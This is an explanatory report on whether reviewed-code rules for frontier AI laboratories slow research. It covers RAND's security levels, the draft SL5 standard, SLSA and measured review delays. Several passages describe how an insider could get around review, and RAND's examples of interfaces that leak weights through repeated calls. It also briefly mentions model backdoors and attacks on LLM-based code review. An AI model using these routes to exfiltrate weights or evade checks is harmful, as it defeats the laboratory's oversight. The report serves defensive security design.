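# Code Review Requirements and Research Speed at Frontier AI Laboratories

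## What reviewed-code rules are and why research strains them

A reviewed-code rule allows code to run in a given computing environment only after someone other than its author has approved it. Companies use such rules where a program can reach customer data or financial records. Proposals for securing frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, extend the rule to the machines that hold a model's weights. Researchers need some of those machines, and they change and rerun experimental code many times a day. People disagree about how far the rule can extend before it slows research, and there is little direct evidence from inside the laboratories to settle the question.

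### Weights, theft and sabotage

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them and the architecture, the fixed structure they fit into, has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Both models are now several generations old, but the large gap between the cost of producing weights and the cost of misusing them explains why security work starts with the weights.

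Secrets other than the weights are harder to protect. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, but an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, as RAND points out. Research know-how is spread across source code, experimental systems and people's heads, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), so there is no single file to guard. A rule about the code that runs beside the weights therefore does less to protect this kind of secret.

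A thief with the weights can run the model on his own hardware. The AI laboratory Anthropic noted in a May 2025 report on its safeguards that the developer's monitoring and restrictions no longer apply there. Sabotage is the other danger. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for SL5, the top of RAND's five-level scale for the protection of weights. The scale runs from amateur attackers (SL1) to top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft aims to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, and it lists inputs that could poison a model or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger. Sabotage does not move a large file out of the building, so alarms on outgoing traffic, which are useful against theft, will not detect it.

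### Why permissions on people are not enough

A laboratory can restrict who may open the weight files. It can also use two-party control, which requires a second person to approve an action or access request, as Anthropic does for employees who need the weights. Neither measure determines what a program may do once it is running.

A training job has to read weights and write new ones. On a shared cluster, a pool of machines that takes in jobs and assigns them hardware, the code in a job runs with the job's permissions, whoever wrote it. Kubernetes is a widely used cluster system, and its maintainers' guide *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to start a workload in a namespace (a named partition of the cluster) implicitly brings access to the secrets and storage volumes in that namespace. The workload can also run under any service account (an identity for a program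 rather than a person) in the namespace.

Suppose an engineer may not download the weights but may launch fine-tuning jobs, which train an existing model further. Three extra lines in a job's script could copy the weights to a folder she can read, send them out in small pieces, or change some of them, all without changing her own permissions. Two-party control would confirm that she had a reason for access, but it would not check the script. This risk is the argument for two-person review, which requires at least one qualified person besides the author to approve a code change.

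How much code needs direct access to the weights is debatable. Thiergart and colleagues say that training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) all need it, and these make up a good part of an AI laboratory's work. RAND, however, argued that most uses do not need flexible read access to the full weights and could go through copy-resistant interfaces. A narrow interface of this kind lets outside code use a model through a small, fixed set of operations, without reading its weights.

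### From edit to running job

The usual path from an edit to a running job has six steps. An engineer changes a file and commits it, which stores a fixed snapshot of the entire codebase. *Source*, part of an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), calls this snapshot a revision. Each revision has an identifier, typically a cryptographic hash, which is a short string that changes if any character in the files changes.

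She then asks for review. At the highest of SLSA's four source levels, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, a line of development on which the system enforces rules. The author can be one of the two. They must agree to the final revision, so if she tidies up the code after the reviewer has approved it, the new version needs review as well.

Next, a separate build system fetches the approved revision and turns it into a runnable program. Google uses a process like this for its own services and locks down the build system so that the employees who use it cannot alter it. The build system also signs a record, called the provenance, that identifies the source code and build process that produced the program and includes the program's fingerprint. The signature verifies the program's origin, but it is evidence of safety only if code must be reviewed before it can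 enter the repository the program was built from.

The engineer then submits her job to the cluster, where an automatic check called admission control decides whether it may start. The check compares the provenance with the policy for the identity under which the job would run. On Google's clusters, a job receives its cryptographic credentials only after it passes, so a rejected job never gets credentials for accessing data. An accepted job runs with the access its credentials grant. Google also has an emergency procedure, called break-glass, that lets someone bypass the check and records the bypass and the stated reason.

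### What each step stops

Security staff call the main danger "insider risk." Google's definition covers both employees who abuse legitimate access and outsiders who have obtained an employee's credentials.

Review is the essential defense against a lone insider, because a second person sees the malicious lines. But an insider who expects review will try to bypass it, and the other steps exist largely to prevent that. If he edits the code after approval, the approval lapses. If he builds from an unreviewed experimental branch, the provenance names that branch and admission control rejects the job. If he swaps the program after the build, it no longer matches the signed fingerprint. He might also leave the code alone and change only a setting at build or launch. SLSA gives the example of a compiler flag that replaces part of a program with something malicious. For that reason, Google puts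 command-line flags and parameters through the same review as code. These checks are worth little without the reviewer, since a malicious program that someone has committed, built and signed in the proper way would pass them all.

Like the lone insider, a thief with a stolen account can propose a change but cannot approve it. The protection fails if he controls a second account, which may be a robot account with review rights. SLSA names control of such an account as a common route around review.

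A reviewer may notice an honest mistake, such as a script that overwrites the wrong file of weights, but the build, the signature and the admission check will not detect it, because the program is exactly what its author meant to submit. Those steps catch a smaller class of error, such as launching a version that was never committed, and the provenance helps identify afterwards which version did the damage.

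Harmful code can pass two-party review if the author and reviewer collude, if the reviewer approves without reading (rubber-stamping), or if the author writes a flaw that looks innocent. SLSA lists all three threats and marks each as "not currently addressed". Against collusion it suggests more reviewers or more senior ones, with diminishing returns. SLSA (2025) also described two-party review itself as controversial in its own community, which had earlier postponed a decision on it for lack of agreement.

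### Product code and research code

These procedures developed around product code, the software behind a service that people use. A team changes such code deliberately and expects each change to stay in service for months, often maintained by colleagues who did not write it. An hour's wait for a reviewer is short compared with that lifetime, and better code is one benefit that justifies the wait.

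One person typically writes research code to answer a question, changes it hourly and throws most of it away once the answer is in. Much of it is written in notebooks, interactive documents in which the researcher runs a few lines, looks at the output and writes a few more. The researcher runs each change without committing it first, so there is no revision for anyone to approve. This contrast with product code is a simplification, because the code for a large training run is long-lived and shared by many people, and some product teams change their software all day.

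The two differ in whether changes depend on each other's results, not in volume. SLSA considers a team that tries to merge 60 changes an hour into its main branch. The branch stays the same for only about a minute at a time, so a reviewer's comparison is out of date almost at once. The remedy is to collect approved changes in a buffer branch and merge them as a batch, which works because the 60 changes come from people who do not need each other's results. A researcher's changes cannot be batched this way because the second depends on what the first one showed.

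Google, which has more experience with mandatory review than most, makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code. In its account of its own system, last updated in May 2024, it lists this work among the few cases that do not suit human review before deployment, and says that alternative controls compensate.

### Six runs in a day

A hypothetical but ordinary day shows when a researcher would need approval. She has an idea for a new penalty term in the objective that training minimises. Each run takes an hour, and she needs 15 minutes to read the result and change the script.

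| Launch | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Adds the penalty term | Training diverges: the error grows |
| 10:15 | Cuts the term's strength to a tenth | Stable, but no improvement |
| 11:30 | Adds lines that log the term's size | The term is far too large on short texts |
| 12:45 | Fixes a bug: the term counted the filler symbols that pad short texts | Clear improvement |
| 14:00 | Same code with a new random seed, to rule out luck | The improvement holds |
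| 15:15 | Restores the original strength | Better still |

The sixth result arrives at 16:15. She keeps the term and the bug fix from the day's work and discards the logging lines and the intermediate settings.

A strict reviewed-code rule would require six approvals, one between each change and its launch, because approval of the 9:00 version does not cover the next one. The 14:00 run would need approval too if settings count as code, even though the script itself has not changed. An earlier version of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* said that cancelling approvals after every new edit "introduces substantial friction". It let software producers accept the risk, cancel the old approvals, or keep them and have someone review at least the last revision.

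Review latency is the time between requesting a review and receiving approval. Iteration time is the time from one experimental idea to the result that informs the next, here 75 minutes. With a review latency of half an hour, iteration time rises to 105 minutes and the sixth result arrives at 19:15. If the reviewer answers each request the next morning, the same six runs take more than a working week. The researcher can do other things while she waits, and the cluster can run other people's jobs unless she has reserved the hardware, but each review still delays the result she needs to plan her next experiment. The reviewer is interrupted six times to check a few lines each time, which makes rubber-stamping more likely.

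Some of this delay is avoidable. Three of the six changes only altered a number, so a reviewer could have approved the script once for any whole-number seed and a set range of strengths for the term. That would have left three approvals. The range would have to be narrow, for the same reason that compiler flags need review.

The risk depends more on what the script can reach. If she tests her term on a small model trained from scratch, on machines with no access to the protected weights, a malicious line could waste computing time and perhaps leak the idea. But if she is fine-tuning the laboratory's best model, any of the six versions of the script could copy that model.

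The dispute is over which code needs review, who should review it, when, and how much review may slow iteration. Some proposals would set the rules according to where the code runs. A weight enclave is an isolated part of a cluster where systems have direct access to protected weights. Tiered research environments are clusters divided by sensitivity, with stricter code rules where those weights are present. For the less sensitive tiers, fast-path signing would automatically sign unreviewed experimental code with a signature that admits it only to restricted environments. The reviewer might be a colleague on the same project, a security engineer or, increasingly, an AI system. A laboratory could also let experiments start at once and rely on post-hoc review, which examines code after it has run. That would not have slowed the researcher on her day of six runs, but it would have come too late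 to stop a copy of the weights from leaving.

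## What published security standards require of research code

A laboratory would have to infer from rules written for other purposes whether a research script needs a second person's approval. The closest guidance is in RAND's recommendations on protecting weights, the draft SL5 standard, SLSA's requirements for source code and an industry brief on basic security. All four call for a second person's approval, but depending on the document, that person may be approving a change to code, access to the weights or a single command. The documents contain little about how closely anyone must read an experiment before it runs.

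### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes an example system for each of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with the measures it considers the minimum. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report stresses that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

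The RAND report covers only theft of model weights, so it doesn't address whether code review would catch sabotage. The research it covers is mostly work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning. It excludes research on smaller models, so its recommendations largely don't apply to a researcher who tests an idea by training a small model from scratch.

SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, requires the laboratory to restrict access to the codebase and the weights, log access to the weights, and check the reputation of outside software before building on it. It does not require anyone to approve a colleague's code. SL2 is meant to stop professional attackers who go after easy targets. It adds rules for "sensitive interactions", RAND's term covering direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects security. Staff need a hardware key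 for these interactions, and the laboratory records them for later inspection. Researchers may still copy the weights to another server if the same protections apply to the copy. SL2 does not require a second person's approval, and RAND notes that it leaves out insider threats, which RAND counts among the biggest remaining risks.

SL3 is the first level to address insider threats and to require the two-person rule, under which at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule by forcing a submission through, editing files directly or using a known flaw in the system. Security personnel must also review sensitive actions before staff can carry them out, which RAND concedes may cause a significant delay. Each copy of the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information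 security officer.

How much research code this covers depends on how "sensitive" is interpreted. Read literally, the SL2 definition includes a fine-tuning script, because it can access the weights. Every new version of the script would then need two approvals and perhaps a security review. Given the rest of SL3, RAND is unlikely to have meant this.

### Three ways to reach the weights

From SL3 upwards, even authorised users get no direct read access to the weights. They work through an arrangement that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three such arrangements, which a security team may reject or add to.

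One is a fixed interface that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, the interface takes in text and returns the model's output. For fine-tuning, RAND sketches two operations. The first runs an input through the model and returns the results of its final layer. The second takes gradients, which show how a change in the final layer would change the error, and carries them back through the model to the input. The researcher writes the rest of the training code.

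The researcher who spent a day adjusting a penalty term could work this way. She would compute the penalty on her own side from the outputs the interface returned, and she could change it six times without changing any protected code. The weights would have to be updated behind the interface, a step that RAND leaves out of its sketch. But if her penalty depended on activity in the middle of the model, the interface would not provide it, and she would have to request a new operation, which requires a change to sensitive code.

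Certifying an interface is harder than checking that it never copies a file. In one of RAND's examples, a function returns a single weight by its position, and a user can call it repeatedly until she has them all. In the other, a function runs the model with any loss function (a formula for scoring the model's errors) the user supplies and returns only the score, but an engineer can still easily use it to extract the weights. A reviewer of interface code therefore has to work out what thousands of calls could reveal, and a colleague who knows the experiment well may not be qualified to do that.

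RAND's two remaining suggestions allow any code but restrict how data can leave. In the first, researchers work with the weights inside a secure environment that caps total output, for instance at less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year. In the second, engineers work on an isolated computer or network with no output cap, but no storage devices may enter or leave the room. RAND would limit the first arrangement to 100 people and the second to 50.

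Both assume that researchers will run code nobody else has read. RAND recommends the output-limited environment for "more flexible or spontaneous interactions", so requiring two approvals for each script would make little sense. The more plausible reading is that two people must approve changes to the interfaces and other security-critical code, while a researcher needs permission to use the environment but not approval of her script. RAND's examples of sensitive interactions at SL3, accessing the weights themselves and editing the interface code, fit this reading. But RAND never explicitly exempts experimental code, and a cautious security team could defend the literal reading.

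If the narrower reading is right, researchers may spend more time rewriting tools to meet SL3 than waiting for reviewers. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, fit none of the three arrangements because they give full access to the weights.

### Where RAND's rules tighten

SL4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. It requires any change to the weight interface code to wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that several people can see it and block it. RAND wants to prevent an attacker who controls more than one employee's device from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. It sets no deadline for the reviewers. The rule delays the first result of an experiment that needs a new interface operation by at least a day, but doesn't affect experiments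 that use existing operations.

RAND also limits what code may run beside the weights. Once the hardware is ready, the weights should sit in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Only "prespecified and audited signed code" runs there, and it decrypts the weights, runs inference and releases only the model's response. Outside connections pass through special hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and supports only a simple set of requests, for inference and, if necessary, training or fine-tuning. These measures seem to leave very little room for the free-form code that SL3 allows, though RAND does not say which of the SL3 arrangements would remain.

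Ordinary research software would also have trouble meeting the requirements. Devices with access may run only approved applications, and approval requires a thorough security review unless there is an important business need. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. Securing them or building replacements would take a very large effort.

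For SL5, RAND's overview adds requirements for a completely isolated network and for software that the laboratory wrote itself or obtained from an extremely reliable supplier. It lists no new rule about who reviews code, but the SL4 rules still apply. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

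The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed more substantially about SL4 and SL5, especially over measures likely to greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. There is therefore less agreement on the stricter code rules at those levels than on the SL3 requirement for two approvals.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed does not imply endorsement, according to the draft.

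The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It reprints NIST's text for each control, which often has blanks for an organisation to fill in, and adds guidance for SL5. Version 0.1 covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. A laboratory can set up a code review procedure much faster than it can build a data centre, so some of the gaps described below may exist only because work on the draft has not yet reached code review.

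Three controls apply to code. Under CM-7(5), a weight enclave may contain only software the laboratory has expressly authorised. Code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it is deployed there. The control also prohibits interactive coding environments in the enclave, including notebooks. This is stricter than RAND's SL3, which lets engineers experiment freely in an isolated room.

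SI-7(15) extends the signature check to the AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's computation. The chip must verify that code is signed before running it, down to the "operator binaries", the small compiled programs that make up a workload. Even if every binary is signed, someone who controls the host computer could combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip's firmware could allow operations to run only in an approved order, or the laboratory could use larger combined programs that it has verified to be safe both alone and in sequence.

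The order of operations rarely changes in a commercial service, but a research experiment may consist entirely of changing it. A researcher testing a new type of layer might need approval for its sequence of operations even if each operation were already approved. The paper lists as an open question whether these mechanisms are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

AC-3(2) requires dual authorisation, meaning that two authorised people must approve certain privileged commands before they take effect. The laboratory decides which commands, with emphasis on operations that involve "covered models", which it has designated as needing SL5 protection, or the keys that protect those models. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a weight custodian, who holds the highest of the draft's five personnel clearances.

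The custodian approves an action, but the control does not require him to read the script behind it. The control also does not specify whether launching a fine-tuning run counts as a weight operation. If a laboratory decides that it does, the researcher with six runs would need dual authorisation six times. Custodians are likely to be few, so a queue for authorisation could form even if code review took no time.

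The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes a similar idea called quorum-based access. It requires two or more privileged administrators to cooperate to carry out a security-critical task, which lowers the risk of both negligent errors and malicious acts. This too is approval of an action, and it would affect a researcher only if her laboratory treated starting a job as a security-critical task.

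Outside the enclaves the draft is much more permissive. CM-7(5) lets code that has not passed "the full human review process" run elsewhere on the SL5 network to allow rapid prototyping. This exception is meant mainly for AI models that write and run research experiments themselves. Those experiments must stay in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. Laboratories are to apply the same principle of express authorisation to software outside the confined machines, while "balancing development velocity with security". Models that do not need SL5 protection can also stay outside the enclaves, so much small-model research could go ahead without prior review, although on a network with no internet connection.

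### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues never define the "full human review process". The phrase implies that code in the enclaves has been through this process, but the rule for enclaves requires only vetting, testing and signing.

The cross-references do not fill the gap. For testing, CM-7(5) refers to SA-11, NIST's control on developer testing and evaluation. NIST leaves the type, frequency, depth and coverage of the tests blank there, and mentions manual code review as one of several approaches that custom software may require. Thiergart and colleagues fill in none of the blanks. Their guidance lists counterfeit detection, the origins of components, configuration settings and physical inspection, which would help someone receiving a delivery of chips but would be of almost no use to a team with a new training script. For signing, CM-7(5) refers to SC-12, which has no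 entry in the draft. In NIST's catalogue, SC-12 covers how to manage cryptographic keys, not what a reviewer must check before code is signed.

One control, AC-4(9), is titled "Human Reviews". It applies to data that automated screening has quarantined as possibly malicious, and the laboratory may choose to review only a sample.

No control in the draft specifies how many people must review code, how closely they must read it or how long they may take. The draft also leaves unclear whether an AI system could do the vetting. The word "human" in the undefined phrase suggests not, but the draft elsewhere warns of inputs designed to compromise "LLM-based code review", so laboratories are evidently expected to use such tools.

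One laboratory might sign a script after automated tests and a ten-minute review by a colleague, while another might send it to a panel that meets once a week. Both could claim to follow CM-7(5), but researchers at the first would work much faster.

### What SLSA asks of a reviewer

SLSA defines reviewers more exactly. At its highest source level, it requires two trusted people, both of whom must be humans authorised by the organisation. If the author is not a trusted person, two reviewers must approve the change.

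Under SLSA, if an AI agent writes the experiment, two humans would have to approve its code because the agent is not a trusted person. A human author would need approval from only one colleague. An organisation may give a "trusted robot" a standing exemption, but SLSA defines this as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence, such as bots that update dependencies or move code between repositories. A coding agent that writes whatever a researcher asks for would be hard to fit into that category without defeating the purpose of the rule.

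SLSA requires two people for a review (a "must") but only recommends that the review cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code (a "should"). It sets no time limit.

The large exception is experimental branches, because the organisation chooses which branches to protect. SLSA's own example protects the main branch and releases but not experimental branches. A laboratory could therefore reach the top level on its main branch without anyone reviewing its research code. SLSA certifies how a version of the code was produced but doesn't restrict where it may run. The rule would affect researchers only if their cluster's admission control rejected code from unprotected branches.

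They would also need further review when an experiment succeeded, because approval holds for only one repository and branch. Code that two people have already approved on one branch needs another review before it moves to the next, except in routine automatic merges such as cutting a release.

A laboratory can suspend the review rule before a deadline, but SLSA requires continuous enforcement, and any version that enters the branch while review is off interrupts that continuity. The laboratory must then restart its claim from a later version. Keeping experiments on a separate branch avoids this problem.

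A laboratory that wants something stricter or more selective can add its own labels to SLSA's signed summary of a version. For example, it could label code that a security engineer has read and have the weight cluster check for that label. In April 2025 SLSA described a related idea that it had not had time to adopt: letting a software producer certify two-party review separately, before meeting all the other requirements of the level below. That would suit a laboratory that wanted to start with the few repositories whose code touches the weights.

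### A second reader for every command

The strictest version of the rule in public debate requires a randomly chosen second person to inspect all of a researcher's code and commands in detail whenever the researcher wants to do something with the weights beyond the most basic uses. Random selection makes collusion harder, since an insider cannot know in advance who will read the code. This version also allows no internet connection in the data centre or the office.

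The published documents support parts of this. The SL5 draft requires the whole network, including offices, to be cut off from the internet. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the secure areas that house the network, though the second doesn't have to watch the first's screen. Dual authorisation applies to some commands, and the enclave rules apply to all code.

The standards do not require reviewers to be selected at random. The closest equivalent is NIST's advice, reprinted in the SL5 draft, that organisations consider rotating dual-authorisation duties to reduce the risk of collusion. RAND proposes random sampling at SL3, but to choose interactions with the weights for manual monitoring, not to choose reviewers. The standards also do not require reviewers to inspect code in detail. SLSA recommends attention to security, RAND asks for a "security review"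 without saying how thorough it should be, and the SL5 draft uses a phrase it does not define.

A laboratory could therefore follow these documents without adopting the harsh rule. They require far less than that rule for code kept away from protected weights, but inside an SL5 enclave their requirements are close to it. A laboratory that took "full human review" to mean line-by-line reading and required dual authorisation for every job would be following the harsh rule except for the random choice of reviewer. The draft's ban on interactive coding is even stricter than the harsh rule, under which a researcher with an inspector beside her could still type a command, see the result and type another.

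| Document | Code covered | Approval required | Exceptions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 and SL2 | SL2 restricts and records use of code that can access the weights | None from a second person | None needed |
| RAND, SL3 | Interface code and other security-relevant code; read literally, any code that can access the weights | Two people for code changes; security staff for sensitive actions | No bypass, but arbitrary code may run under an output cap or in an isolated room |
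| RAND, SL4 | As SL3, plus code in trusted execution environments and applications on devices with access | As SL3, with a 24-hour minimum wait for interface changes; audit and signature; security review of applications | An application may skip its review if there is an important business need |
| RAND, SL5 overview | As SL4, with software only from the laboratory or an extremely reliable supplier | Nothing new on code review | None listed |
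| Thiergart and colleagues, weight enclaves | All code | Testing, vetting and a signature, with no set number of reviewers; dual authorisation for commands the laboratory designates | None; interactive coding banned |
| Thiergart and colleagues, rest of the SL5 network | Software outside confined machines | Express authorisation, in a form the laboratory chooses | Experiments in confined machines need no full human review |
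| SLSA, highest source level | Changes to protected branches | Two trusted people, for the final version | Unprotected branches; trusted robots |

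## Measured delays and costs of code review

None of these standards limits how long a reviewer may take. Software companies log that time, and researchers at Google, Meta and Microsoft have published some of the results. The figures come from product engineering, and nearly all measure waiting time, which is only part of the burden of review.

Reading a change takes up the reviewer's working time. Both people also lose time switching tasks, since the reviewer has to interrupt her own work and the author has to recall a change he put aside hours earlier. Some changes are never written because the author expects the answer to arrive too late to be useful, and this loss leaves no record. These effects can vary independently. For example, a reviewer may need only five minutes for a change that has been in her queue since yesterday, in which case reading faster would hardly shorten the delay.

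### How long reviews take

The largest sample comes from Google, where Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed logs of 9 million reviewed changes, along with 12 interviews and 44 survey responses. The median wait for first feedback was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones, according to a passage from the study quoted in Graphite's *Critique and Gerrit*. The median time for the whole review was under four hours. Rigby and Bird had earlier reported a median of 17.5 hours to approval outside Google.

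Google's changes are small, which probably speeds up review. *Notes on Paper "Modern Code Review"* (2019), a reader's summary of the study, gives a median of 24 lines. Over a tenth of changes alter a single line, and fewer than a quarter have more than one reviewer. Small changes get quick reviews, but quick reviews also encourage engineers to submit small changes, and logs from one company can't separate the two effects. Google's engineers ask for review much less often than a researcher would have to under a strict rule. The median author submits about three changes a week, while the researcher with six runs in a day would need up to 30 approvals in a working week.

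Meta reviews every change, and in early 2021 its median change waited a few hours (Meta, 2022). This figure is not directly comparable with Google's four hours, which cover the whole process. Meta's measure, Time in Review, adds up only the periods when a change is waiting for a reviewer to act. Microsoft's researchers, whose trial is described below, measured the time from when an engineer opened a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review) to when it closed, including any time the author spent revising it or doing something else.

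A long time between request and approval does not by itself prove that the reviewer was slow, because the author can cause much of the delay. In *Nudge*, Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues (2020) examined 200 Microsoft pull requests that had been open for at least two weeks and found that reviewers were holding up 70 of them and authors the other 130. The sample included only these long-open pull requests, so the ratio may not hold for ordinary changes.

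### What the median hides

Half of Meta's changes waited no more than a few hours, but the wait at the 75th percentile was as much as a day. Engineer's Codex's *How Google takes the pain out of code reviews* quotes a similar figure for Google, where about 70 per cent of weekday changes enter the codebase within 24 hours of going out for review.

Meta compared its code review logs with a company-wide survey and found that people whose slowest quarter of changes took longer were less satisfied with review. Dissatisfaction rose with the wait, with no threshold at which a wait became intolerable, according to DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter summary of Meta's research. Meta then targeted the 75th percentile of review time instead of the median. The link is only a correlation, and engineers who work on difficult code may both wait longer and have more to complain about.

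Occasional slow reviews matter more to a researcher than to most engineers. Suppose three reviews in four take two hours and the fourth takes 24 hours, so the median is two hours and the mean is 7.5. An engineer with several unrelated changes can work on the others while one is stuck, so the median fairly describes her ordinary week. A researcher whose experiments each depend on the previous result has to wait for every review in turn. Six consecutive approvals would take 12 hours if each took the median time, but they take 45 hours on average. If the waits are independent, the chance that none of the six is slow is less than one in five.

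The delays on the researcher's six review requests wouldn't be fully independent, since the requests would probably go to the same colleague. The delays would cluster on days when that colleague is busy, but the average delay would stay the same. Few colleagues can judge an unfamiliar experiment, so it would probably wait longer for review than a routine one.

### Whether waiting lowers output

The best evidence that review delays might not matter much also comes from Google. *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) combined logs with survey answers from 2,139 engineers, who each answered twice, nine months apart. The engineers rated their own productivity over the previous three months on a five-point scale, and the study compared the change in each person's rating with the change in 39 possible causes. Comparing people with themselves removes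 the effect of fixed differences, such as skill or education, that would bias a comparison between engineers.

The logged wait for review had no detectable effect on engineers' self-rated productivity. Doubling an engineer's median wait was associated with a drop of less than 0.1% in her rating, far too small to distinguish from chance, and the 90th percentile of her waits predicted her rating no better. But there was a statistically strong association between engineers saying that slow code review hindered them more than before and rating themselves less productive.

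It isn't obvious how to reconcile the two results. The harm may come from an occasional review that blocks something important, which a three-month percentile would miss. An engineer who has had a bad quarter may also blame her reviewers for it, since she answers both questions in the same survey. Cheng and colleagues checked the direction of cause for code quality, their main subject, but not for review. They also measured how productive engineers felt rather than their output, although they showed that this feeling tracks some logged measures of output.

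Their finding on build times may be more useful for research. Engineers whose slowest builds got longer did report lower productivity. An engineer waits for a build before she can see what a change does, but she usually waits for review after she has tried the change, believes it works and can start on something else. This difference doesn't fully explain the results, because test times also delay feedback on a change and had no such effect. Still, a rule requiring approval before each run would make researchers wait for review before they could see what a change does. The finding that review waits do little harm comes from engineers who could run their code before anyone had read it, so it should not be applied to researchers who could not.

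### Two trials of reminders

Microsoft and Meta both ran randomised trials of reminders for code reviewers. Reminders might be enough if reviews are slow because reviewers forget, but if the reading itself takes long, a company needs more reviewers or smaller changes.

Microsoft's Nudge service predicts how long a pull request should take and posts a comment when the request is overdue. A fuller version doesn't comment if anyone has been active on the request in the past day, and it identifies whether the author or a reviewer is causing the delay. Maddila and colleagues randomly assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests in 147 repositories to the full version, the basic version or no reminder. Requests stayed open for an average of 197 hours without a reminder, 113 hours with the basic version and 78 hours with the full version, which was about 60 per cent less than with no reminder. Developers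 marked most of the basic reminders as unhelpful and most of the full ones as helpful.

The 60 per cent figure applies only to requests that were already late, and abandoned requests counted as finished. More seriously, Microsoft assigned reminders by request, not by reviewer, so one reviewer could have had some requests with reminders and some without. If a reminder led her to handle one request at the expense of another without a reminder, the first would have finished sooner and the second later, and the difference between the groups would overstate the company's overall gain. Maddila and colleagues accept that Nudge reorders people's work without reducing it. They did not measure whether hurried reviewers missed more problems, but argued that quality should be unaffected and left a rigorous test to future work. A later rollout to 8,000 repositories had no comparison group.

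*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a trial at Meta in which a bot messaged the reviewers most likely to respond when nobody had acted on a change for 24 hours. According to DX, the trial lasted 28 days, with about 15,000 engineers receiving reminders and 16,000 not. Shan and colleagues randomised clusters of engineers, and people who often reviewed each other's changes were usually in the same cluster. This made a reminder less likely to take a reviewer's time away from a change in the other group.

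At Meta, average time in review fell by 6.8 per cent, a barely statistically significant result. The time to a reviewer's first action fell by 9.9 per cent, and the share of changes that took more than three days to close fell by about 12 per cent. These effects are much smaller than Microsoft's, partly because Meta averaged over all changes, including the many that never went stale. Meta's figures are the better guide to how much faster review would become overall at a company.

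Meta did check for one kind of harm, rubber-stamping, by tracking "Eyeball Time", the total time that reviewers spend looking at a change. Eyeball Time did not fall significantly in the trial. This is some reassurance that reviewers did not start approving changes unread, but the metric does not measure whether they missed flaws in the changes they looked at.

Neither system would have helped the researcher with her six runs. Meta's bot waited a day before it sent anything, and without required approval she would have finished all six by then. Microsoft's predictions were also in days. A laboratory could set the threshold at ten minutes and put a reviewer on call, but that would mean staffing code review like a help desk, which neither trial tested.

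### What happened when authors doubled their output

The most recent evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studies a mid-sized business software company that sped up code writing but left human review largely unchanged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year (merging adds a change to the shared codebase). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

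The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of people writing code also grew, so total volume rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its early 2025 level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before the rise in volume | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
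| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. By the end of the period, almost a third of changes had no human review. Automated reviewers had taken over part of the work, though how well they find faults is a separate question.

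He and colleagues timed pull requests from the first saved edit to the merge, so their figures include some writing time as well as review. The 90th percentile climbed to about 66 hours during 2025 before falling again. For changes that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because fewer changes received this kind of review.

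The company's records did not show any damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these measures as coarse signals because they miss outages, faults that surface late and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are weaker still as evidence about weight security, because engineers undo a change when they notice a problem, and a line that secretly copies weights would work as its author intended. None of the studies tested whether a hurried reviewer would catch a planted malicious change.

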